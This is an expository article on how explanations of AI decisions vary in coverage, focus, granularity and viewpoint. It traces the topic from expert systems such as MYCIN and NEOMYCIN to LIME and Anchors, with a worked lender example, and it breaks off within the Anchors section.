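# Adjusting the Scope and Detail of Explanations of AI Reasoning

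## What can be adjusted in an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is a branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Much of its work concerns black boxes, models whose inner workings are secret or too complex for a person to follow. Such a model takes an input (a loan application, a chest X-ray, a question) and returns an output. An explanation gives reasons for that output in terms its audience can understand. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of research on interpreting language models, divides the task into extracting an insight into how the system works and communicating it to a particular audience. By this definition, a list of importance scores becomes an explanation only when it comes with a readable display and some guidance on how to read it.

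Communicating an insight nearly always means leaving something out, and how much depends on the reader. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe an explanation as an interface that must be both an accurate stand-in for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. They point out that a person facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while someone deciding on a loan may have time for a longer and more exhaustive one. The designer of an explanation, or its reader if the design allows it, can vary four things: how many cases the explanation applies to (coverage), which part of the reasoning it shows (focus), how large its units are (granularity) and which of several possible accounts it gives (viewpoint).

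### A lender with four facts

For example, an invented lender records four yes/no features of each applicant: a high income, no past default, a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not), and an address in a certain postcode. It ignores the postcode and approves anyone who has either a guarantor or both a high income and no past default.

Four yes/no features make 16 possible applicants; suppose all 16 are equally likely. Eight have a guarantor, and the lender approves all of them. Of the eight without one, only two have both a high income and a clean record (they differ in postcode), and the lender approves those as well. That makes 10 approvals and 6 refusals. Because the rule is known here, unlike with a real black box, anyone can check an explanation against it.

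### Coverage

A local explanation concerns one output. Suppose the lender approves an applicant with a high income, no past default and no guarantor. "High income and no past default" fully explains the approval, because the lender would still approve if the other two features were different. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call this a sufficient reason, meaning a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are, with no smaller part of the set doing the same. High income alone is not sufficient, because the lender refuses people with a high income, a past default and no guarantor. A sufficient reason also applies to everyone who shares those values, in this case 4 of the 16 applicants, a coverage of 25%.

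A global explanation describes the model's behaviour on all inputs. For the lender, this is the full rule. A regional explanation covers a defined group of inputs, so it is more general than an explanation of a single case and more specific than a global one. For example, among the eight applicants without a guarantor, the lender approves exactly those with a high income and no past default. This explanation covers half of all applicants and correctly predicts every approval and refusal among them. *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising black-box models, proposed the regional category and suggested reading such explanations as exceptions to the global pattern.

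Regions in a real model are harder to see than the lender's, so someone has to find them. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) measures how much worse the prediction for each case gets when the predictor is built without a given feature. It then groups cases in which the same features matter to a similar degree, and gives each group a shared explanation.

Coverage can also vary continuously. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) worked with surrogates, which are simple models fitted to imitate a complex one either everywhere or near one input. They fitted a linear model to a neural network's behaviour inside a circle around the case they wanted to explain, then changed the radius. One of the two input features counted in favour of the outcome in the widest circle but against it in the narrower ones. Changing the coverage can therefore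 reverse what a reader learns about a feature, and an explanation that does not state its coverage is hard to interpret.

### Focus, granularity and viewpoint

Focus is the choice of which part of a reasoning structure to show while the rest stays hidden or summarised. A reasoning structure consists of the rules, steps, arguments or internal components that lead to an output, and the links between them, and it can be large. The lender's structure has two routes to approval joined by an "or". For a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out text before it answers, the most visible candidate is that text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers may instead show users a reasoning summary, a shorter text written by a model. Researchers can also draw an attribution graph, which shows the internal features of a language model that contributed to one output and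 how those features influenced each other.

The links between parts are easy to lose in the process. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) separates explaining every part of a model from explaining how the parts combine, and counts a model as fully explained only when both are complete. Suppose a reader correctly identifies the lender's three relevant features but misses the "or" in the rule and assumes that applicants need all three. The reader would then expect only 2 of the 16 applicants to get a loan, when 10 actually do.

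Granularity is the size of the units an explanation uses. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) explains a network's predictions of which recipes people like, and sorts 277 ingredients into 36 classes and 12 broader classes. The same preference can therefore be described in terms of spaghetti, dry pasta or pasta. For text, the units can be words or phrases. In a fact-checking example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), the important single words are "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The phrase-level explanation links "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County", which is much closer to how a person would describe the connection.

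Some papers use the word "granularity" more broadly than this. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels by audience. The general public gets a plain account, doctors get an overview followed by the evidence (a pneumonia-like pattern, then the 2 cm opacity in the right lower lung that supports it), and developers get weights and activations. The doctor's version is a change of granularity in the strict sense. The developer's version also changes the focus, from the patient's symptoms to the inside of the model, and a developer might well want a coarse picture of that. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), on explanations of image classifiers, uses the word for how specific the category is. General dog features explain why a picture shows a dog, while the blue eyes or the fur pattern answer a different question, why it shows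 a husky.

Viewpoint matters when the same output can be explained in more than one way. Suppose a loan applicant has a high income, no past default and a guarantor. "High income and no past default" is a sufficient reason for the approval, and so is "has a guarantor", though the two have no feature in common. Darwiche and Hirth describe a similar case in which a classifier admits college applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one further condition. Their applicant Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience. Passing the exam is enough for admission when combined with either of the other two. They conclude that no single property of Greg's can follow the word "because", and define the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". The complete reason for the loan applicant's approval is the lender's whole rule, so a local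 explanation that omits nothing can be as long as a global one.

Explanations can also differ in the side they support or the audience they are meant for. They can differ in all these ways without contradicting each other, though explanation methods do sometimes give contradictory accounts of the same output.

The four choices are independent of one another. The lender's decisions allow any combination of coverage and granularity:

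| Coverage | Coarse units | Fine units |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant (high income, no default, no guarantor) | The applicant's own finances were good enough. | High income and no past default were enough; a guarantor or another postcode would have changed nothing. |
| All applicants | The lender accepts sound personal finances or outside security. | The lender approves applicants with a high income and no past default, and applicants with a guarantor. |

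The literature often conflates scope and detail. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) illustrates granularity with a model of house prices in which location matters most overall but size matters more for one particular home. Location and size are the same kind of unit, so the two explanations differ in how many homes they cover, not in their level of detail. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) separates scope, its word for the choice between local and global, from the format of an explanation.

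The confusion has a practical cause. Global explanations in fine units soon become too big to read. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) cites psychological findings that people can handle about four or five interacting variables at once, and adds that the number of values matters too. Three yes/no features give 8 combinations to keep in mind, while three features with ten values each give 1,000.

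### Fidelity, and why longer is not always better

Fidelity is how often a simplified model gives the same output as the model it explains. For the lender it takes only counting:

| Global explanation | Features used | Matching decisions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approve | 0 | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |
| Approve if there is a guarantor | 1 | 14 of 16 | 87.5% |
| The best rule using any two features | 2 | 14 of 16 | 87.5% |
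| Approve if high income and no past default, or if there is a guarantor | 3 | 16 of 16 | 100% |

The guarantor rule is wrong only for the two applicants who get a loan on their own finances. Adding income to the rule does not help. Of the four applicants with a high income and no guarantor, the lender approves two and refuses two, so a rule that does not include past defaults gets two wrong whichever way it treats the four. Adding the default record instead has the same problem, and adding the postcode does not help either. Pairs that leave out the guarantor do worse still, at 62.5% accuracy.

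A longer explanation can be less accurate than a shorter one. "Approve if high income and no past default" uses two features and matches 10 of the 16 decisions, no more than "always approve". But the same rule made no mistakes among applicants without a guarantor. Poyiadzi and colleagues also found in their experiments that when a surrogate covers fewer cases, it can reach higher fidelity at the same complexity, or the same fidelity with less complexity.

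The required level of fidelity is a choice. Fossemò and colleagues formally define a model as an explanation of a black box on a region of inputs if its error there is within a set tolerance of the lowest achievable error and its complexity is below a set limit. A global explanation covers every input of interest, and a local one covers only those within some distance of a given case. For the lender, the one-feature guarantor rule is a valid global explanation if the tolerance is two errors in 16. If the tolerance is one error, a valid global explanation needs at least three features.

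Whether adding a feature improves an explanation also depends on the measure. Koriche and Bounia pick a set of features, draw pairs of inputs that agree on those features, and measure how often the model treats both inputs alike. For the lender, the result is 81.25% with the guarantor alone and 87.5% with the guarantor and income, so by this measure income does add something. If a reader knows only that an applicant has no guarantor, refusal is the better guess. If the reader also knows that the applicant's income is not high, refusal is certain. Fidelity, which measures how well a rule imitates the model, does not reflect that gain because the guess stays the same.

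### Faithful, plausible and useful

An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong about how a decision was made. Suppose the lender's software checks for a guarantor first and, if it finds one, approves the application without processing the rest of the form. The full rule still matches all 16 decisions. But for the applicant with all three advantages, "high income and no past default" now describes information the software never used. It is still a sufficient reason for approval, but it lacks faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Surrogates are especially prone to this problem because, as *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) notes, they usually work differently from the system they imitate. Reasoning traces can have the same problem. Sun warns that a coherent trace may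 justify an answer after the fact without reflecting what led to it.

Researchers check fidelity far more often than faithfulness, probably because outputs are easy to compare. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations. They found 34 sources that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original model's, and 3 that compare the internal reasoning. Terminology also varies between papers. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" for faithfulness, and "coverage" for whether a method can produce an explanation for every case. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) calls agreement with the decision "decision fidelity" and treats it as part of faithfulness.

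Plausibility is whether an explanation seems right to its reader, and it can conflict with faithfulness. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An explanation that pointed to the animal's ears would have been more plausible than one that pointed to the snow, but it would have been false. Sun found a similar tension when comparing highlighted words, word pairs and phrase pairs. The phrase pairs did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between agreement with the passages that human annotators had marked and one test of faithfulness, which checks whether the model's confidence drops when the highlighted text is removed.

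An explanation is useful if it helps the reader do something, so its usefulness depends on who is reading. An applicant with a low income, a past default and no guarantor cannot do much about the income or the default soon. For that person, the useful part of the lender's rule is that a guarantor would be enough. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender discriminates by postcode needs a statement about all 16 applicants. An explanation of one approval will not answer that question, even if it is correct, faithful and plausible.

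## Expert systems that let users choose the level of detail, 1975 to 1990

Expert systems were programs that stored a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and used it to give advice. A group at Stanford University developed one of them, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Like the invented lender, MYCIN worked from rules that anyone could read, so its designers could see how it reached a conclusion and only had to decide how much of the reasoning to show.

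MYCIN's explanation features grew out of debugging. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the MYCIN group, Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the rule in use. The group then wrote a routine that translated the rules from code into English so that doctors could read them too. Over the next two years, Randall Davis turned RULE into a WHY command that could show the whole chain of rules, one rule at a time, and added a HOW command.

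### Moving up and down the rules

MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could draw a conclusion about identity and tried to establish each rule's conditions. Each condition became a new goal, and if no rule could settle it, the program asked the doctor. MYCIN recorded this process as a tree with the main goal at the top. WHY moved up the tree from the current question towards that goal, and HOW moved down into the support for a statement. Each rule also had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly to believe its conclusion if its conditions definitely held, with 1 meaning certainty.

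Scott, Clancey and colleagues show in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how a doctor could use the two commands. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists three facts already established: the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), it is rod-shaped, and it can grow with or without oxygen. Given these facts, the reply continues, rule 37 provides strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.

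A second WHY moves one level up, to rule 3, which uses the category to work out the organism's identity. The doctor can also move down the tree with HOW. "HOW 1.3" refers to the third fact in the first reply, the one about oxygen, and the program names rule 27 as its source. For "HOW 1.1", which refers to the Gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question, because that branch of the tree ends in an answer the doctor typed.

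The two commands changed the focus of the explanation, but its granularity stayed at one rule per answer. Its coverage was limited to a single patient, although MYCIN had a separate question-answering facility that could also explain its rules in general. The program treated a question as being about the current case if it named a particular organism, such as ORGANISM-1, and as being about the general rules if it did not. When a user asked how it decided that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, it could list the five relevant rules and summarise the factors they generally used, which were the site of the culture, the Gram stain and the shape of the organism.

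### Measuring the size of a step

A doctor who wanted the overall argument still had to type WHY again and again. Davis dealt with this in TEIRESIAS, a program that explained MYCIN's behaviour and helped experts correct its rules. In *Explanation*, Davis (1980) assumed that replaying a program's actions is an effective explanation if the level of detail is right. In his example of a chess program, "It picked the best choice" explains very little, while a list of register operations obscures the chess with pointless detail. For MYCIN, he took the use of one rule as the smallest unit. TEIRESIAS therefore could not explain anything smaller than a rule, but it could merge several rules into one answer.

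To do that, it needed some idea of how far apart two points in the tree were. Davis borrowed loosely from information theory and defined the size of a step as

size of a step = −log(CF),

where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a CF of 1 and a size of 0, so it adds nothing to the distance. The less certain the rule, the longer the step. TEIRESIAS scaled the whole distance from the current question to the top of the tree to 10, and a number after WHY told it how much of that distance to cover in one answer.

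Davis's example is a question about whether an organism was present in significant numbers. Three rules lead upwards from it, and with natural logarithms their sizes are as follows:

| Rule | Inference | CF | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | Significant numbers suggest a disease that needs treatment | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 21 | If so, the place the sample came from is a site of infection | 1.0 | 0 |
| 95 | Infection in the abdomen or pelvis suggests treating for Enterobacteriaceae | 0.9 | 0.105 |

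Together the three rules measure 0.21, which Davis put at roughly two-fifths of the way to the top. It would be exactly two-fifths if, for instance, the rest of the route were three more rules, each with a CF of 0.9, for a total of 0.53. (The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because it cancels out in the scaling.) "WHY 4" therefore merged the three rules into one statement, that the program needed information about the numbers to determine which organisms the treatment should cover. If that was too abrupt, the doctor could type EXPLAIN to see the same stretch in full, or "EXPLAIN 2" to see it in steps about half as large.

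Davis saw no formal justification for taking the logarithms of certainty factors, since they are not probabilities, and the formula took no account of what the user already knew. He thought of it as a "dial", useful for asking for more or less but not for its absolute settings. Even as a dial it has an odd scale, because it measures doubt, which is a poor guide to how hard a step is to follow. A rule with a CF of 0.2 counts for about fifteen times as much as one with 0.9. Another of MYCIN's rules states that if the culture came from blood, the organism entered through the gut and the patient's defences are weak, then treatment should definitely cover a group of bacteria called *Bacteroides*. This rule has a CF of 1 and so a size of 0, although a student might well learn more from it than from anything else in the consultation.

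### Rating the concepts and the reader

Wallis and Shortliffe reported in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982) that users seldom used the numbered WHY command. They attributed this to users having to add a number to get a summary, and thought it would be better if the system could tell when a summary was appropriate. They gave no usage figures. It is also possible that doctors did not want summaries, or did not know what adding a number such as 4 would do.

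Their own prototype moved most of the work from the user to the person who built the knowledge base. The builder rated both the complexity and the importance of every concept. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program then set a level of detail, by default two points above that rating, and showed the concepts whose complexity lay between the user's expertise and this level. It left out simpler concepts, which the user presumably knew, and more complex ones, which would be too much to take in. Each request for more detail raised the level by two points.

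Two exceptions kept the result coherent. The program always showed both ends of a chain, and it also showed any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise. Where it skipped a concept, it generated a broader statement to bridge the gap. The authors' example is the chain by which hyperparathyroidism, an overactivity of the parathyroid glands, leads to kidney stones:

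| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | | | |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | | | shown |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | shown | shown |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
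| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | | shown | shown |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | shown | shown | shown |

A user with an expertise of 3 gets a complexity range of 3 to 5 and a two-step answer that the gland disorder raises calcium in the blood, which causes stones. Asking for more detail widens the range to 3 to 7 and adds bone breakdown and urinary calcium to the answer. For a user with an expertise of 6, the range is 6 to 8. Blood calcium falls below this range, but it is still included because it has an importance of 8.

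At expertise 7, the same rules omit blood calcium, because its importance is only one point above the user's level, and they also omit bone breakdown. The explanation would go straight from bone cells to calcium in the urine. The scheme depends on experts being able to fill in the steps between, which they presumably can.

Rules also had complexity ratings, because a complicated mechanism can connect two simple ideas. If a rule was too complex for the user but the concepts on either side of it were not, the program added a short justification written by the builder. For inferences from an effect back to its cause, it also listed other possible causes. When asked why bilirubin (a breakdown product of red blood cells) in the fluid around a fetus implies that the fetus's blood cells are being destroyed, the program described how bilirubin gets into the fluid. It then gave two other possible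 explanations, both involving the mother's blood, which make the inference uncertain.

Wallis and Shortliffe also discussed, but did not build, a "focusing" setting that would have limited how many steps of the chain the program traced. They suggested raising the level of detail whenever the focus was narrow. Focus and level of detail are separate controls here, but a designer might want to link them because a reader who sees fewer steps can take in more detail about each.

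The scheme's weak point is its fixed ratings, because the importance of a concept depends on the question. Its designers noted that biochemical detail is unimportant for understanding hormonal disorders in general but important for understanding glycogen storage diseases, and they wanted later systems to work out the ratings dynamically. A single number for expertise is also crude, since a doctor may know a lot about hormones and little about bacteria.

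Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, reviews several other ways to set the level of detail. A system called BLAH reported everything down to a chosen depth in the reasoning tree and nothing below it. This worked only if each procedure had a descriptive name, because at the lowest visible level users saw only the name. UMFE asked users whether they understood a particular concept and, if they did, assumed they also understood related concepts of the same importance. Southwick points out that when a system infers what users know from their behaviour, users who notice it adapting may learn which responses produce the style they want. The system is then no longer modelling what they know.

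### What the rules left out

All these methods selected from a chain of reasoning that the system already contained. William Clancey found that much was missing from this chain when he built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. He reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN's explanations could help a student surprisingly little, even though experts had supplied the rules and MYCIN could already explain how it used them.

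MYCIN could not justify its rules. One rule advises against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it does not include the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. WHY could show where the program used the rule, and HOW could show that the patient was seven years old, but neither could show why tetracycline was harmful. Clancey concluded that although MYCIN could state its immediate steps, it "cannot explain them on any level of detail". Davis had already noticed that the system could use the fact that an infection began in hospital as evidence for a certain organism, but could not explain that the organism is common in hospitals.

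The gap also matters outside the classroom, because someone who knows that the tetracycline rule exists to prevent stained teeth also knows when to break it, for example when the infection might kill the child.

MYCIN's rules also left out strategy. One rule about meningitis checks first that the patient has meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and then whether the patient is taking steroids. Its author ordered these checks from general to specific, but the rule records only a list of conditions. Some of MYCIN's ordering had no medical reason. Whether it asked about alcoholism before steroids depended on the order in which people had entered the rules, so a truthful answer to "why are you asking this now?" would be a rule number.

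Changing the step size could not supply knowledge missing from the rules, because a larger step only merges rules and a smaller one only separates them. Clancey also found that the missing detail often lay in more general concepts, not finer ones. For example, a rule linking a low white blood cell count to certain bacteria is hard to understand by itself. It makes sense once someone explains that a low count is a form of weakened immunity, which lets organisms that normally live in the body cause infections, and that these bacteria are among those organisms. This longer explanation moves from the specific count to general ideas, then back to the specific bacteria. A biochemical account of the same link would be more detailed but probably less helpful, at least at first.

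Clancey tested the idea with a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as stages in the general course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, it stated that alcoholics can breathe in organisms from the mouth and throat and have weaker defences. The reader had to know the remaining stages already.

Justifications of this kind may not be faithful to the program's reasoning. Clancey observed that doctors often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or came up with a reason slowly and tentatively. Like MYCIN, they went straight from the data to the conclusion. An explanation that mentions growing bone may be true and helpful, but it does not describe a step that the program took. Even a false explanation can help. Medical students have long used the idea of "bacteria eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points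 to bacteria, though biologists have since discredited that account.

### NEOMYCIN and the explanation of strategy

Clancey responded by reorganising MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which separated the medical facts from the procedure for making a diagnosis. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a procedure of 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 "metarules" that determined which task to carry out next. None of them mentioned medicine. The reorganisation took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules, because nobody had recorded what each condition was for.

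In NEOMYCIN, the WHY and HOW commands moved through tasks instead of medical rules. If a user entered WHY when NEOMYCIN asked how severe a patient's headache was, the program replied that it was trying to characterise the information just obtained, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. Repeating WHY led to broader tasks, first considering recent findings thoroughly and then gathering the patient's main problems.

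Users could also ask for an abstract version, which left out the headache and gave only the principle that the program looks for a feature that characterises the latest finding. This version covers more cases, since the principle applies to any symptom of any patient. MYCIN could not have given such an answer, because its strategy existed only in the order of its rules and conditions.

NEOMYCIN filled one of Clancey's two gaps. It could explain why it asked a question at a certain point, but justifying its metarules remained future work. Its explanations included every task and metarule, and Hasling and colleagues still hoped to develop rules for choosing a reasonable level of detail for each user.

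### XPLAIN and steps meant for particular readers

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, William Swartout argued that translating a program's code into English can tell a user what the program does but not why doing it is reasonable. Programmers need the knowledge that would justify the program's behavior only while they are writing it, and that knowledge does not appear in the finished code.

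His system, XPLAIN, therefore wrote the program itself and recorded how it did so. Swartout applied it to advice on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. As Southwick describes it, XPLAIN started with a model of the facts and causes in the field and a set of general principles for achieving goals. A component called the Writer divided the overall goal into smaller and smaller ones until it reached steps the computer could carry out. The record of these divisions linked each step in the finished program to the medical knowledge behind it. This also eases the worry about faithfulness, because the justification helped produce the program, even though the program did not work through it again for each patient.

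A full trace of an expert system's reasoning also includes bookkeeping and efficiency steps that serve the computer and mean nothing to a doctor. To let XPLAIN leave these out, Swartout attached a viewpoint to steps in the general principles, indicating which type of user should see them. XPLAIN then omitted the steps that did not match the user's viewpoint. In a hypothetical example, a step that converts units could carry a programmer's viewpoint, so a doctor's explanation would not include it.

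Complexity ratings could not have done this, because a bookkeeping step can be simple and still not interest a doctor. NEOMYCIN made a smaller adjustment for its audience. Users said at the start whether they were experts in medicine or in the system, and the program changed some of its wording to match. For example, system experts read that a finding "triggers" a hypothesis, while doctors read that it "is strongly associated with" the hypothesis. In both XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN, the builders decided in advance what each type of reader needed. XPLAIN's viewpoints also selected from a single line of reasoning and did not offer a different argument for the same advice.

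### How the designers judged their explanations

A survey of 200 physicians, cited in the MYCIN group's history, found that high-quality explanation was the most important requirement for an acceptable medical advice system. But designers could not infer from this general preference how long explanations should be or who should set their length.

There was much less evidence about the explanations themselves. Davis thought MYCIN's reasoning was intuitive enough that doctors would understand a replay of it, but acknowledged that he had not tried to prove this formally. Wallis and Shortliffe presented four sample dialogues, which they had edited for readability because their prototype accepted only fixed-format input and had no English interface. Hasling and colleagues mentioned trials in which users needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate explanations of strategy,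 but reported no numbers.

Failures such as GUIDON provided the most informative checks. In 1979 and 1980 the MYCIN group also held a series of seminars to review inadequate answers that the system had given to users. They traced many of these to the missing justifications. Other answers were poor because the program did not use earlier parts of the conversation or misinterpreted what the user wanted to know. Some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before, and the right level of detail did not help if the program answered the wrong question.

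Southwick suggested judging an explanation by whether it lets the user act on the system's conclusion or refute it. Davis, Wallis and Shortliffe, and Hasling and colleagues reported no test of that kind. Later experiments on how much detail people want gave different readers the same conclusion at different levels of detail and compared how well they understood it, but these earlier researchers did not. The two-point margin that determined how much every user saw in Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype was just a default.

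## From one prediction to the whole model, 2016 to 2026

A classifier trained on data has no human-written rules, like MYCIN's, to translate into English. A random forest with 1,000 decision trees is open to inspection but too large for anyone to follow. In the 2010s, researchers therefore often explained such models without examining their internal workings. They fed in inputs, recorded the outputs and fitted a simpler description to the pattern. A simple description is easiest to fit close to a single case, so the best-known methods began with local explanations, and later work has tried to extend them to more cases.

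### LIME and its neighbourhood

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME explains a classifier's output for a single input by fitting a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any kind of model.

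To explain how a classifier labelled a document, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. The closer a copy is to the original, the more it counts. LIME then selects a few words and finds the weights for them that best reproduce the classifier's outputs. For a photograph, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

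L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

The first term measures how badly g imitates the classifier f near the input x, and the second measures how complex g is. For linear models, the first term is a weighted squared error:

L = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and D is the distance from the original. In the text experiments, Ω is zero for explanations of up to K words and infinite for longer ones, so K is a length limit. Ribeiro and colleagues kept K fixed but suggested it could be as high as the user can handle.

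The width σ controls coverage. A copy at a distance of σ gets 37% of the full weight, and one twice as far away gets 2%. To see what this does, take the lender's applicant with a high income, no past default and no guarantor. Suppose LIME samples every combination of the four features, and applicants who differ in k features are √k apart. The linear model then has these weights (the postcode always gets zero):

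| Width σ | High income | No past default | Having a guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With a narrow neighbourhood, the explanation is that the applicant's own finances were good enough. With a wide one, the most important feature is whether the applicant has a guarantor, and this one doesn't. Both explanations are reasonable, but they summarise different groups of applicants.

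Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough to check, each using at most ten words to classify a review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. They also built the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, deliberately training it on misleading photographs. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. After the students saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

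### Choosing a few explanations to represent the model

The students needed only ten examples because the classifier had one glaring fault. Someone checking an ordinary model might have thousands of explanations to choose from and time to read a dozen. To help with this, the LIME paper added SP-LIME ("submodular pick"), which selects a small set of explanations, up to a limit the user sets.

SP-LIME first scores the importance of each feature j across all the explanations, using the square root of its summed absolute weights:

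I(j) = √(Σ |w(i, j)|),

where w(i, j) is the weight of feature j in explanation i. The score of a set V of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in it at least once:

c(V) = Σ I(j), summed over every feature j that appears in V.

Suppose LIME produces three explanations of the lender's decisions. A includes income and the default record, B includes only the guarantor, and C includes only income. All the weights are 1. Income appears twice, so its importance is √2, or about 1.41, and the other two features each have an importance of 1. By itself, A scores 2.41, C scores 1.41 and B scores 1.

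Finding the best set is too slow when there are many explanations, so SP-LIME works greedily, adding the explanation that raises the score most at each step. Here it picks A first. Adding B then raises the score to 3.41, while adding C would leave it at 2.41 because A already shows income. With a budget of two explanations, the user sees A and B.

The greedy choice always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. This guarantee depends on the score being submodular, which means an explanation never adds more to the score of a large set than it would to the score of a smaller set contained in it.

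The score counts features, though, not the cases an explanation applies to. A and B together include everything the lender considers, but a user couldn't learn from them that income and the default record only work in combination. SP-LIME also ignores the sign of the weights. If income counted in favour of one applicant and against another, showing the second explanation after the first would not increase the score.

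SP-LIME still helped people in the paper's experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on new web pages, because it relied on accidental cues such as email headers. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would have favored the wrong classifier. Online workers who saw explanations of six documents were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, and they did better when SP-LIME chose the documents than when they were chosen at random.

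### Anchors and explicit coverage

Two years later, in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), the same researchers criticised LIME for leaving unclear which inputs an explanation covers. Their example is a model that judges whether a sentence is positive. LIME's explanation for "This movie is not bad" gives "not" a positive weight. A reader could easily apply that to a sentence containing "not good", where it is wrong.

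An anchor explains a prediction with a rule that specifies which inputs it covers. For example, if "not" and "bad" both appear in a text, the model will almost always predict a positive sentiment, whatever the other words are. An anchor resembles a sufficient reason, but allows a small risk of error. Its coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy the rule, and its precision is the share of those inputs that get the same output as the original case. Both depend on how the method generates altered inputs. The method searches for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is very probably at least 95%.

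The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For the applicant with good finances and no guarantor, the empty rule has a precision of 62.5%, the lender's overall approval rate. Adding "high income" raises the precision to 75%, and then adding "no past default" raises it to 100%. With a real model, the search has to estimate these figures by sampling. It uses most of its samples on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart, and keeps several candidates at each stage so that one poor choice doesn't ruin the result.

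The rule "high income and no past default" covers 25% of the lender's applicants, and "guarantor" covers 50%. Two of the 16 applicants satisfy both rules, so together the rules cover 62.5% of applicants, including every approval. Two more anchors, "no guarantor and no high income" and "no guarantor and a past default", cover every refusal, so four local explanations are enough to describe the whole model.

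Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on three sets of personal data with three models each. A simulated user was right 93% to 100% of the time when applying each Anchors rule wherever its conditions held, and 66% to 81% of the time when applying LIME's weights to every case. But a single anchor covered only 1% to 29% of cases on average. For one model predicting whether released prisoners would reoffend, the average was 4.8%, and ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half the cases.

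They also asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs, or to answer "I don't know" if they weren't very confident. The table gives the share of the students' actual predictions that were correct:

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% |
| Predicting reoffending | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Questions about a first image | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% |
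| Questions about a second image | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% |

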